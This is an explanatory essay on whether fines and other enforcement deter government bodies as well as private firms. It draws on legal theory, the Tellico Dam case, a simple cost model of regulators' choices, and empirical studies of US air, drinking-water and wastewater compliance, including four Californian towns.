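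Another possible explanation is historical. Because governments started out with sovereign immunity, many modern laws have opened them to some claims but not others. Legislators may have left part of that immunity in place without thinking much about future budgets.

In 1953 the Supreme Court held that the federal government was immune from claims over an explosion and fire in Texas City. Congress voted in 1955 to compensate the victims anyway, with a limit of $25,000 for each claimant. The government eventually paid $17.1 million, less than 6 percent of even the lowest estimate of the losses. Congress evidently felt obliged to pay something but was also anxious to limit the cost. This supports Rosenthal's claim that officials mind paying, but we can't tell from this case whether they then made similar accidents less likely.

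### What each side predicts

Rosenthal and Levinson disagree less than it first appears. Rosenthal agrees that a popular policy may survive expensive lawsuits and that nobody can put a price on political gains and losses. He expects governments to have a clear incentive to prevent harm at least when prevention is cheap, harm is likely and the payment would be large. He claims only that governments will spend more on safety than they would if they never had to pay, not that they will spend the efficient amount. In the earlier formula, he thinks w is above zero but does not claim that it is 1. Levinson thinks w varies too much with local politics to be of much use for prediction.

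Under Rosenthal's account, fines should somewhat reduce violations such as a public plant's missing filter, and reduce them more when the fines take up a large share of the money that politicians can allocate. Under Levinson's, there should be no consistent relationship between fines and violations. Both accounts imply that fines do little to prevent violations that win votes, so cases like random police searches cannot show which is right. Neglected maintenance is a better test because voters do not want the harm itself, though they may like what the savings pay for.

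One test would be to compare injuries before and after a state changes its liability laws, with states that kept theirs as controls. Washington was the only state without such immunity when Rosenthal wrote, and some observers blamed this for serious financial strain. If he is right, people there should suffer fewer injuries from bad roads or careless public employees than people in otherwise similar states. A single state would be weak evidence, since it may differ from its neighbours in many ways. States may also change their liability laws during a financial crisis, when they are cutting maintenance too.

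The test has to count injuries or violations rather than payments. Chicago employed risk managers, who can prevent harm, and lawyers, who can defeat claims afterwards. Both reduce what the city pays, but defeating a valid claim doesn't make residents safer. Similarly, a public body that responds to a fine by challenging the next one in court is not responding as the regulator intended.

A study would also need to separate the effect of the payment from that of the publicity. Myriam Gilles, another law professor, disagreed with Levinson and argued that lawsuits deter officials by uncovering embarrassing facts. Rosenthal doubts this, because the major scandals he considers came to light in other ways. The police beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles, for instance, caused public outrage well before anybody sued. But if Gilles is right about the effect of bad publicity, a reprimand might have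 much of the deterrent effect of a fine without taking money from the service.

### Directors have protection too

The comparison so far assumes a director whose income rises and falls with profit. Many employees of large firms have no such stake, and employers in both sectors usually pay the damages that staff would otherwise owe for mistakes at work. Rosenthal explains that this is the simplest way to keep fear of lawsuits from making staff less productive. He also cites concern that company managers focused on quarterly profits and share prices neglect longer-term dangers to the firm. A chief executive who plans to leave in three years may therefore care as little as a mayor does about a fine in year six.

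Shareholders also have a protection that taxpayers lack, because the law limits their loss to what they invested. If the company that owns the factory is worth only 2 million, a fine of 6 million costs its owners 2 million. Their expected penalty is then 0.2 × 2 million = 0.4 million, so on the figures alone they will not buy a filter for 1 million. A city can raise taxes to pay the whole fine, so the same penalty could put more financial pressure on the city than on a small company.

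Some public bodies also resemble companies more than a national ministry does. Christopher Serkin, another law professor, argues that small local governments respond to financial costs because property taxes largely fund them. Homeowners pay for the government's mistakes through their taxes and benefit from its successes through the value of their houses, much as shareholders lose or gain through the price of their shares. The households in Inkster whose taxes rose to pay for a police settlement had a direct reason to question the town's officials. Rosenthal is not persuaded, because voters and property owners are different groups, and most projects noticeably change the value of very few homes.

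The difference between a director and an agency head is one of degree, and within each sector fines affect some leaders more than others. An owner who manages her own profitable factory probably feels a fine most. The salaried manager of a large company feels it less, and so may the head of a government corporation, which has customers and accounts but no private shareholders. The head of a ministry that gets its fines refunded has the least financial reason to care, and the threat of dismissal or public embarrassment is likely to matter more to her than the size of the fine.

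## Why do regulators go easier on other governments, and how much easier?

Regulators are often reluctant to fine private firms, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s that regulators are even more reluctant to fine other parts of government.

### Can one agency make another behave?

*Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 essay by the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, now online at National Affairs, is about policies that succeed only if one agency changes what another does. Wilson and Rachal thought such policies were increasingly common, and that the difficulty of making them work might matter more than the familiar complaints about red tape and inefficiency.

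Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, identifies four obstacles to regulating public bodies as strictly as private ones. One is that regulators may have less financial leverage over them. The government can pressure a private hospital by threatening its payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes, but it can't do this to Veterans Administration hospitals, which Congress funds separately. Another is that public bodies have goals that compete with the rule. The Boston Housing Authority, which had an abysmal record of complying with the housing code, pointed to its duty to keep rents low.

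A regulator also has no control over another agency's budget, staff or structure, but it can end a private company's contract or take the company to court. Finally, agencies are independent of one another and can find allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal thought courts could not settle disputes between agencies, because most constitutional scholars believed this would breach the separation of powers.

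They concluded, in a passage Konisky and Teodoro quote, that "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." On this view, people who want strict regulation may do better to leave services in private hands.

Koppell objects that all their examples concern public bodies, so they cannot show that private firms are easier to regulate. He also doubts some of the contrasts. A regulator would rarely cut off a private hospital's Medicare money, because the step is so drastic. Regulators of private industries also have to balance competing goals, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it had to promote airlines as well as keep them safe.

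Koppell compared 16 published case studies, eight of public bodies and eight of private ones. Regulators had a cooperative relationship with the bodies they oversaw in four of the public cases and two of the private ones. Courts played an active part in four public cases and two private ones, which is the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal expected. Koppell classified the cases himself and stresses how few there were, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

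Wilson and Richardson's *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* compared three large public electric utilities with private ones in the same states, California, Florida and Texas. Regulators and campaigners in all three states were pressing utilities to save energy instead of building power stations. Interviews with managers and officials, for a study completed in 1982, suggested that the private utilities had done more to save energy. Southern California Edison, a private utility, had 500 employees working on conservation and local management, and its programme saved an estimated 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1981. An official at the public utility in Los Angeles called conservation "counterproductive to unit costs."

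Wilson and Richardson argue that public ownership protected managers from political pressure instead of exposing them to it. But the two kinds of utility also had different overseers. State commissions with professional staff set the private utilities' prices, and often approved an increase only if the company took strong steps to save energy. Lay boards or city councils with almost no staff oversaw the public utilities. The cities also took a share of their utilities' revenue, including $55.3 million from the Los Angeles utility in 1983–84, so they had little reason to want lower sales. The comparison is therefore better evidence of weak oversight of public utilities than of how one regulator treats public and private offenders under the same rule.

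### The Tellico Dam

A well-known case of a public body escaping a rule involves the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation that sells electricity. In 1967 it began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects do not threaten the survival of an endangered species.

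According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Department of the Interior listed the fish as endangered in 1975 and found that the reservoir would destroy its habitat. The department's wildlife service tried to settle the matter informally, but TVA would only consider moving the fish to another river. Local citizens and conservation groups eventually sued TVA.

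The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably threaten the fish's survival but refused to stop it. The dam was about 80 percent complete, and abandoning it would have wasted $53 million of the $78 million already spent. An appeals court reversed his decision and ordered work to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in June 1978. TVA had been telling the congressional committees that controlled its funding that the Act did not apply to a project so far along. The committees kept recommending money for the dam, and Congress kept approving it.

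Later in 1978, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a cabinet-level panel that can exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the panel unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its staff had found that finishing the dam would have similar economic costs and benefits to partly removing it and developing the area around a free-flowing river, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979).

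TVA lost in the Supreme Court and before a panel that Congress had set up to hear such cases, but it then won in Congress. In September 1979 the Senate voted 48 to 44 to accept a clause in a spending bill that exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act and every other federal law. President Carter's administration opposed the exemption, but he signed the bill, according to LCV's *Endangered Species* (1979), a conservation group's record of the vote. TVA closed the floodgates that November, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

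In the Fernald case, Justice Souter doubted that a federal agency would defy a court order. TVA obeyed the order against it until Congress changed the law. A regulator would learn from this that even if it wins every legal argument against a public body, legislators can undo the win by changing the law.

Tellico is a single case, and people remember it because it was so unusual. In a book cited by Konisky and Teodoro, Robert Durant found that TVA also resisted the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but he was optimistic overall that government could regulate itself.

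Private industry can win exemptions too. On 31 March 2026 the same committee exempted all oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act (Nilsen, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, CNN, 2026). Only about 50 Rice's whales are left, all of them in the Gulf. The defence secretary had asked for the exemption on national security grounds, and the law leaves the committee little choice once he finds it necessary (Mondaq, *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*, 2026). The decision benefits private drillers much as Congress's decision benefited TVA, so political allies may matter as much as public ownership.

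### When is a penalty worth the trouble?

Konisky and Teodoro turned these ideas into a general theory. A regulator that finds a violation can either tolerate it or punish it. Let T be the cost to the regulator of tolerating the violation, which they treat as the harm done when the policy fails. Let K be the cost of imposing a penalty, and q the chance that the violator gets the penalty overturned by a court or legislature. If that happens, the regulator has spent K and the violation still goes unpunished, so it loses T as well. It therefore punishes when

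T > K + qT.

Suppose a private plant's violation does harm worth 100, a penalty costs the regulator 40, and the plant has a one-in-ten chance of overturning it. The regulator punishes the plant because the harm is greater than 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 50.

Now suppose a public plant commits the same violation, but a penalty costs the regulator 60 and has an even chance of being overturned. The right-hand side is now 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 110, so the regulator lets the violation pass. Neither change would have been enough by itself, because punishing would cost 70 with K at 60 and q still at 0.1, and 90 with K still at 40 and q at 0.5.

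Rearranging the condition gives the smallest harm that the regulator will punish, K / (1 − q), which is about 44 for the private plant and 120 for the public one. The public plant can therefore do almost three times as much harm before the regulator acts.

A given amount of pollution does the same harm whether a public body or a private firm emits it. But K is likely to be higher for a public body because the regulator may need its services. Regulators may also sympathise with its managers because they know how hard it is to find money in the public sector, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

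Konisky and Teodoro expect public bodies to win more of their appeals than private companies do, because public bodies have friends in legislatures and elsewhere in government. They cite the Tellico Dam as an example. Koppell is less sure, because private companies have more money for lobbying and fewer limits on political activity, so they may be better at winning political support than many agencies.

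The regulator's choice of which violations to punish affects the probability of punishment, p. Suppose the harm from violations is spread evenly between 0 and 200, inspectors detect one violation in four, and K and q are as above. The regulator then punishes about 78 percent of detected private violations and 40 percent of detected public ones, so the probability of punishment is about 0.19 for a private plant and 0.1 for a public one. With a fine of 6 million, the expected penalties are about 1.17 million and 0.6 million, so the private plant buys the 1 million filter and the public plant does not. This happens even though no parent government refunds the fine and the two managers care equally about money.

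The theory predicts that regulators will punish public bodies less often than private firms, and that public bodies will break the rules more often. The second prediction also depends on how politically difficult it is to raise money for compliance.

In practice, regulators have more than two choices. A warning letter takes little work to send and gives the recipient little to appeal against, so K and q should both be low. On this reasoning, a regulator reluctant to confront a public body should still send it warnings about as often as it does a private firm, and the difference should appear in the fines.

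### Comparing power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested the predictions on two US laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. For air pollution, they used federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (346 public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public). They chose these facilities because public and private ones do much the same work, which makes them easier to compare.

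The drinking water records covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Together they supplied about 250 million people, and only 480 were privately owned.

The analysis compared public and private facilities in the same state and year. For air pollution, it adjusted for whether a site was a major source of pollution, whether it was a power plant or a hospital, and its recent inspections, violations and punishments. For water, it adjusted for the number of people served, whether the utility used groundwater or bought its water from a supplier, whether its system was first listed after 1981, and its recent record. Both comparisons also adjusted for the county's racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment.

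The table gives the results. "Significant" means that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if ownership made no difference.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Absolute difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site breaks air rules during a year | 9% more likely | about 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Site is a "high-priority violator" of air rules during a year | 20% more likely | about 1 percentage point | Yes |
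| Water health violations | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Water monitoring violations | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
| Any sanction for a site breaking air rules | 1% less likely | close to zero | No |
| Fine for a site breaking air rules | 20% less likely | about 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal enforcement action for a utility breaking water rules | – | about 3 percentage points less likely | No |

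The percentages make the differences in violations look larger than they are. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase means roughly one more violator per hundred sites. About 5 percent of sites were high-priority violators, which often fail repeatedly to meet the main pollution limits, so one more per hundred sites is a 20 percent increase.

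An extra 0.02 health violations a year at a public water utility is one more every 50 years, and an extra 0.18 monitoring violations a year is one more every five or six years. A health violation means the water contains too much of a contaminant or the utility failed to use a required treatment. A monitoring violation means the utility failed to test the water or report the results properly. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are better evidence about management, because a utility that draws from a dirty river may struggle to meet health limits however well its staff work.

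The analysis may understate the differences. It adjusts for whether a site broke the rules in the previous year, so if public ownership contributed to that earlier violation, the estimate leaves out part of the effect of ownership. Konisky and Teodoro also ran the analysis without this adjustment, and the results held.

Konisky and Teodoro then repeated the air analysis for all types of facility that report to the federal government. Public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to the variety of facilities, which makes like-for-like comparison harder. They may be right, but we still cannot assume that the results for power plants and hospitals apply to every public body.

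Konisky and Teodoro's results for water also conflict with the conclusion that two economists, Wallsten and Kosec, drew from a 2008 study of US water systems, which was that public and private systems complied about equally well once other factors were held constant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's figures do contain several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly match their own results once they allow for differences in method.

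### How much easier do regulators go?

To study punishment, Konisky and Teodoro looked only at facilities that had broken the rules. Regulators were almost equally likely to take some action against public and private power plants and hospitals, but they were about 20 percent less likely to fine the public ones. The difference was five percentage points, which implies that in a typical state about 25 in 100 actions against private sites included a fine, compared with about 20 in 100 against public ones.

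This fits the prediction about warning letters, since the actions studied ranged from notices of violation to binding orders and fines. Regulators apparently act on violations by public agencies as often as on private ones, but fine the agencies less often.

The evidence on water utilities is weaker. Formal enforcement actions, such as citations, fines and binding orders, were about three percentage points less likely against public utilities than against private ones. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 18 times in 100. Because there were few private utilities to compare, the data are consistent with both a substantial gap and no gap.

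Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap still counts as evidence because they had records for almost every regulated facility and did not need to generalise from a sample. The gap did exist in those years, but we can't tell from this whether ownership caused it or whether it would appear again. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), a short summary for policymakers, lists all three enforcement gaps without mentioning that only the difference in fines is well supported and the other two could be due to chance.

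A 20 percent difference matters most to a public body that is close to the point of complying. In the filter example, cutting the probability of a fine by a fifth, from 0.2 to 0.16, lowers the expected penalty from 1.2 million to 0.96 million, so a plant that needs a 1 million filter no longer buys it. If the ten factories in the earlier example all faced this lower penalty, three would still comply, compared with four before. The reluctance that Konisky and Teodoro measured would therefore weaken deterrence but not remove it. Refunding half of each fine would have a larger effect.

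### Lower fines from courts and penalty rules

Even when a regulator seeks a fine, a judge may reduce it. Konisky and Teodoro cite a 1999 study of American environmental lawsuits by Ringquist and Emmert, which found evidence that courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned violators. If judges cut fines on public plants by a quarter, for example, the 6 million fine would become 4.5 million. With p already down to 0.16, the expected penalty would be 0.72 million, and only two of the ten factories would comply.

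Written penalty rules can also favour an offender that is short of money. *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) describes how California's regional water boards set fines. Staff calculate a starting figure from the seriousness of the violation and the sensitivity of the polluted water, then adjust it for several factors, including whether the violator acted deliberately, how much it saved by breaking the rule, and whether it can afford to pay. A town with a small budget could ask for a lower fine because it cannot afford the full amount, as a struggling company could.

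The board can change the staff's figure for a fine, and the violator can negotiate. From 2009 to 2015, the final fine differed from the staff's figure in 24 percent of cases. Board members serve part-time and must live or work in the region. On average, one or two of a board's seven members come from the public sector. Some of these are mayors, who may know how hard it is for a town to pay a fine.

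California also limits this discretion by setting a minimum fine of $3,000 for each serious violation. The same minimum applies to lesser violations when a plant commits at least four of them in six months. But $3,000 is far less than most new equipment costs.

### Could something other than leniency explain the gap?

Public bodies might break rules more often because they run older plants. Konisky and Teodoro had no data on the age of power plants and hospitals. For water systems, they knew only whether each was listed before or after 1981, so a utility with pipes from 1900 counts the same as one with pipes from 1975. If governments own more of the old plants, some of the apparent effect of public ownership is due to age. Age could also affect fines, because regulators may go easier on a manager who inherited the problem.

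Another possibility is that public bodies serve poorer people, who cannot pay for improvements. The analysis adjusted for county income and poverty, but a public hospital in a poor district of a rich county would still look better off than it is.

Kang and Silveira found that local income affects punishment too. Their estimates for Californian sewage plants between 2000 and 2014 suggest that regulators saw violations in high-income counties as more damaging (a higher T in Konisky and Teodoro's terms) and easier to punish (a lower K). If public bodies tend to serve poorer communities, they could receive fewer fines even if regulators don't care who owns them.

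Some public bodies are also providers of last resort, which must serve people nobody else will. A private utility can avoid an area with bad pipes, but the public one may have to take it on. This raises the cost of compliance, so it could explain much of the gap in violations between public and private utilities, regardless of how well fines work. It may also explain some of the leniency, because if a fine forces a provider of last resort to cut services, the regulator has nobody to replace it with.

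Regulators may also have good reasons to fine some offenders less. Fining a plant takes staff time and achieves little if the filter it needs would cost far more than the expected penalty. Kang and Silveira modeled how regulators choose penalties and how sewage plants respond, and fitted the model to California's records. They estimate that if every plant faced a regulator with the same preferences, the variation in how strictly regulators punish similar violations would fall by only 11 percent. They attribute most of the variation to differences in the plants' compliance costs.

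This suggests that some of the 20 percent gap in fines could be a sensible response to higher compliance costs at public bodies. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns one type of plant in one state, while Konisky and Teodoro studied power plants and hospitals across the country. The model also suggests that if regulators put a high value on clean water and punishing violators placed almost no burden on them, violations would fall by about half and total fines would rise by 77 percent. This simulation shows the most that strictness could achieve, and it does not assess whether the extra cost to plants would be worthwhile.

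Some leniency may be missing from the records. GAO reported in 2011 that states failed to pass on some drinking water violations to the federal government, though it found no consistent pattern in which ones they left out. Konisky and Teodoro suspect that any bias would favour public utilities. A regulator reluctant to fine a city may also be reluctant to record its violations. If so, the true gap in violations is larger than the measured one, and the true gap in fines may be too, because the missing cases are those in which the regulator was most lenient.

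Wilson and Rachal's doubts led them to suggest keeping services in private hands. Konisky warns against drawing that conclusion from his own results. He told Indiana University that privatisation can bring other problems, including less accountability and overspending on infrastructure, and that governments could instead give public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply. A difference of one offender per hundred power plants and hospitals is also a weak reason to sell them.

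## When public bodies are punished, do they comply more?

A public body can break the rules more often than a firm and still respond when a regulator punishes it. A more direct test of whether fines deter public bodies weakly is to follow facilities over time and see whether violations fall after a punishment, and whether they fall further at private facilities than at public ones. Two economists ran this test for water pollution and got a result that critics of fines would not expect.

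### One law, two kinds of owner

Dietrich Earnhart of the University of Kansas and Sarah Jacobson of Williams College studied facilities that discharge wastewater under US Clean Water Act permits, which limit how much of each pollutant a facility may release. According to *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary from the KU Institute for Policy & Social Research, they used monthly records from September 1997 to January 2016 for 2,515 large facilities in six states, more than a third of all such facilities in the country. Governments owned 1,787 of them (1,346 municipal sewage works and 441 other facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants), and private owners had the other 728.

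Earnhart and Jacobson found a statistically significant drop in violations at government-owned facilities after a regulator took enforcement action against them, but no significant effect at private facilities. The summary doesn't include the size of the drop, so we can't tell how many violations a typical action prevented.

Part of the analysis compared each facility with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between facilities, such as their location. This comparison can still mislead, because regulators tend to act after a bad spell, which often ends by itself. If a sewage works that usually breaks its limits twice a year does so five times, receives an order, and then returns to two, the order may not have caused the improvement. But this would make enforcement look more effective at private facilities too, so it does not easily explain why only the public ones improved.

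The effect may also have been significant only for government-owned facilities because of sample size. The sample had fewer than half as many private facilities, so an effect of the same size would be harder to detect among them. According to the summary, however, most of the results show a stronger response from government-owned facilities, which is better evidence of a real difference than the two separate tests are. At the least, the study does not support the idea that public bodies ignore punishment.

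### Violating more and responding more

This result is compatible with Konisky and Teodoro's finding that public facilities break environmental laws more often than private ones. Suppose public plants average six violations a year and private plants four. If an enforcement action cuts the public figure to 4.5 and the private one to 3.8, the public plants have responded much more strongly but still commit more violations.

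In Earnhart and Jacobson's figures, municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, but were much more diligent about filing legally required reports. A manager can file a report on time without new equipment, whereas meeting a pollution limit may depend on rainfall, on what households and factories pour into the sewer, and on whether the council will pay for repairs. The summary attributes some of the pollution violations to forces beyond the managers' control.

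The 441 other government facilities committed fewer pollution violations than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro found that public power plants and hospitals committed more Clean Air Act violations than private ones, so which group violates more may depend on the law and the type of facility.

The two studies also seem to disagree about leniency, since Earnhart and Jacobson found that regulators acted against municipal sewage works more often than against private facilities. This is partly because sewage works are a special case. Regulators gave less attention to public hospitals, power plants and similar facilities than to private ones, which is closer to what Konisky and Teodoro found. Regulators can also act against a group more often and still be lenient towards it. If municipal works committed 50 percent more violations than private plants and received 20 percent more enforcement actions,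 each violation would be less likely to bring a punishment.

### Did the order or the money do it?

The enforcement actions Earnhart and Jacobson studied include orders as well as fines, so their result shows that public bodies respond to being singled out by a regulator, but not whether they respond to losing money. An order can work without any payment. It may set a deadline, bring inspectors back to check, and help a manager make the case to the council for a new filter.

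Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines significantly reduced water pollution violations, both at the fined firm and at others under the same regulator, and that milder enforcement actions did substantially less. If many of the actions in Earnhart and Jacobson's data were mild, that could explain why private facilities barely reacted. Public facilities would then have responded even to mild measures.

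A fine might also work partly by drawing a firm's attention to one rule, since a firm cannot attend to every rule at once. *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2012) analyses the survey in which managers of chemical plants said they would try harder after a fine even if they faced the same risks as before. It cites a study of video rental customers, who returned fewer films late once they had paid a late fee, although the fee had not changed, and work on workplace safety by Scholz and Gray, who stressed the role of surprise. Fines could draw a city council's attention in the same way, since it has many responsibilities besides sewage. However, the survey covered private plants, and only 27 percent of those contacted completed it.

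### Eleven penalties in Kansas

Earnhart (2004), in *Panel Data Analysis of Regulatory Factors Shaping Environmental Performance*, followed 40 large, publicly owned sewage works in Kansas from 1990 to 1998. He measured biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen bacteria use to break down the waste in the water, and divided each plant's monthly figure by its permitted limit. On average the plants discharged about half of what their permits allowed, though the worst reading was more than 14 times the limit.

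Regulators rarely punished these plants. Over nine years, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took one formal enforcement action against them and the state agency took ten. Earnhart counted consent orders, required repairs and fines together, so this study cannot isolate the effect of fines either.

His simplest model pools all the plants and months. In it, plants discharged about 11 percent less relative to their limits in the year after an action. When he gave each plant its own baseline, a past action was associated with discharges about 23 percent higher. The increase is more likely to reflect regulators punishing plants with failing equipment, which can take years to rebuild, than punishment making the plants worse. With only 11 actions, a few slow rebuilds could produce the whole pattern.

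Earnhart called some of these results odd and thought that a separate baseline for each plant did not adequately account for differences in size and treatment technology. Later researchers have still cited his research on sewage plants as evidence that penalties reduce pollution. Because the answer depends so much on the model, the Kansas study is weak evidence either way.

The result for inspections was more consistent. Each additional state inspection in the previous 12 months was associated with about 4 percent lower discharges, both in the simple model and in the model with separate baselines. Federal inspections had no clear effect. An inspection costs the plant nothing directly, so this adds slightly to the evidence that oversight matters to public managers even without a payment, although inspections also raise the chance of a later penalty.

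Earnhart also tested whether the sewage plants responded to penalties on others. The plants discharged less in years when the EPA punished more Kansas polluters of any kind. But their performance was improving through most of the decade anyway, and by 1998 discharges were roughly a third lower than in 1991 after he controlled for other factors. He therefore called this evidence of general deterrence "merely suggestive".

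The evidence is stronger for private plants. In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) studied several hundred large American manufacturers and found that a penalty on one plant reduced pollution at others under the same state regulator, even in different industries. It also increased pollution at competing plants in other states, probably because they took over some of the penalised plant's production. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this increase could cancel up to 70 percent of the benefit. A city sewage works has no competitor to take its customers, so punishing one should not shift pollution in this way. But because the study covered manufacturers, it doesn't show whether punishing one city would influence others.

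### California makes its fines certain

California offers a cleaner test of financial penalties, because its minimum fine stayed at $3,000 while regulators changed how reliably they imposed it. The fine took effect in 2000, but short-staffed regulators enforced it in only about a quarter of cases. By 2007 they had a backlog of more than 12,000 violations at more than 450 facilities. In 2008 the state water board set out to clear the backlog, and by March 2009 it had dealt with 99 percent of it. Until then, many facilities had never paid one of these fines. The change sharply raised p in the standard model, so the expected penalty for a violation rose from about $750 to much closer to the full $3,000.

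Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, used this jump to study how plants reacted. They looked first at late reports, which are cheap to avoid. Private dischargers filed far fewer of them after 2008. Municipal sewage works showed no such drop, but they already filed few late reports, so they had less room to improve. This is the study's only comparison of public and private offenders facing the same fine, and it is weak evidence for either side of the argument.

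They studied the effect on pollution only at municipal sewage works. They compared California with a weighted mix of 33 other states whose sewage works had a similar record before 2008, and followed both for the next eight years. They found no evidence that the fines affected ammonia, solids or biological oxygen demand. Pathogens such as *E. coli* fell somewhat. But when the team repeated the calculation for each of the other states, as if that state had changed its policy, gaps of that size appeared too often (p = 0.12) for them to draw a firm conclusion.

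The fines look more effective in the raw totals. The sampled works in California broke their limits 359 times a year on average before 2008 and 259 times a year afterwards, while the average comparison state went from 499 to 565. But the states were already on different trends before the change, and the difference largely vanished in the matched comparison, including when the team measured the rate of violations instead of the average level of pollution. The works were also discharging at half their limits or less on average, so a large improvement at a few bad plants might not show up in that figure.

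The simplest explanation for the weak effect is that a $3,000 fine is too small. One sewage works operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000". A plant would have to expect 334 violations before the fines exceeded the cost of a $1 million filter. One city budgeted about $30,000 a year for fines and treated them as part of the cost of running a sewer. The standard model predicts this response from any offender, public or private, whose expected penalty is far below its compliance cost, so it doesn't show that public bodies are harder to deter than firms.

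How California collected the money may also matter. To clear the backlog, the board let violators acknowledge what they owed and pay without a formal case. A fine handled as a routine bill needs little attention from senior managers. If the public facilities in Earnhart and Jacobson's study were responding to orders and scrutiny, that could explain why these small automatic payments had less effect. But the two studies also measured different things, since one followed individual plants after a punishment and the other followed average pollution across a whole state.

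### What four towns did

Treves and colleagues also examined four Californian towns in detail. They chose the towns to show a range of outcomes, so we can't infer from them how common each outcome is.

Pismo Beach, a city of about 8,000 people, received about $375,000 in fines between 2000 and 2005. It spent more than $300,000 on interim improvements, and violations fell even before it finished a $14 million overhaul of the plant in 2006. The savings could easily explain the interim work, since avoiding fines of about $75,000 a year would have repaid it in about four years. They don't explain the overhaul, because the fines came to less than 3 percent of its cost. But the fines also drew local press coverage, and the mayor complained of "money thrown away". The city also tried to escape them by having a bill introduced in the state legislature that would have made it eligible for relief.

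Violations in Paso Robles, a city of about 30,000, rose from about ten a year to more than 100 in 2015, despite fines of nearly $1 million between 2004 and 2016. Much of the problem was salt from water softeners in homes and businesses, which the sewage works could not control. The city hoped to connect to a softer water supply, but local opposition to the cost delayed the project for five years, even though the city was fined nearly $500,000 in that time. A $49 million upgrade finally brought the plant into compliance.

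Colfax, a city of about 2,000 people, used a provision that lets small, poor communities spend their fines on fixing the problem that led to them. It put about $750,000 in fines toward projects, including part of the cost of a new treatment plant, while it was laying off staff to cover a budget shortfall. By 2015 it was almost fully compliant. Letting a city keep its fine should weaken deterrence, but the city can spend the money only on compliance. Giving up some deterrence to get the problem fixed may be worthwhile for a town that couldn't otherwise have afforded the repair.

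Treves and colleagues compared seven plants that used this option with similar plants that paid in cash. Discharges at the seven fell by an average of 25.8 percentage points relative to their limits, but the result was only marginally significant and weakened under other assumptions. The plants had also volunteered, and towns motivated enough to apply may have improved anyway.

The district in the ski resort town of Soda Springs came into compliance while regulators were mostly not fining it. After a first round of fines in 2007, regulators gave the district until 2016 or 2017 to meet new limits, sparing it perhaps $960,000 in fines. During that time it built public support and borrowed from the state for a $19.5 million upgrade, and by 2017 it was consistently within its limits. Its compliance can't be credited to fines, although the district knew they would resume if it missed the deadline.

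In all four towns, the main obstacle was getting somebody to approve a large sum of money. Erin Mustain, a state water board engineer who co-wrote the study, recalled an operator who urged regulators to fine his own plant so that the city council would approve the upgrades it needed. He saw the fine as a useful argument, and its size probably mattered less than the council hearing about it. Prompt penalties matter for the same reason. Another manager complained that his city received about six years of violations all at once, which made it look irresponsible over faults it could have fixed earlier.

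### Changing who can be fined

A change in the law that newly exposes a public body to fines can also provide a test of whether punishment improves compliance. Three such changes are worth examining, but a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading for each.

The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 exposed American federal agencies to fines under hazardous-waste law, but its effect on compliance is hard to isolate. A before-and-after comparison would naturally start with the gap that Justice White quoted that year between the Defense and Energy departments' compliance rate and industry's. However, the Act also required the EPA to inspect federal hazardous-waste sites every year, and more inspections uncover more violations, so the official record could have worsened while conduct improved. Congress delayed the threat of fines for three years for waste that was both hazardous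 and radioactive, which was among the Energy Department's hardest problems. Weapons production was also shrinking as the Cold War ended, which reduced new waste regardless of fines. The Fernald plant, for example, had stopped making uranium metal in 1989.

The Postal Service is a better candidate for testing whether penalties make public bodies comply more. Until 1998 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, could inspect post offices but not fine them. Congress then put the Postal Service under the same penalties as private employers. Most other federal agencies stayed exempt, and private parcel carriers had been liable all along, so both can serve as comparisons. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fell from 9 to 7 at the Postal Service and from 9 to 8 at private carriers over the same years. Better equipment or safer vans could explain the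 drop they shared, so the fines could account for at most one fewer injury per 100 workers. A researcher would also have to allow for the regulator's 2002 changes to the rules on which injuries employers must record.

The largest fines on public bodies are imposed on whole countries. The EU's Court of Justice can order a member state to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty or both, usually when the state has ignored an earlier judgment. If the state refuses to pay, the European Commission can deduct the money from the state's EU funding, which makes these fines unusually hard to avoid.

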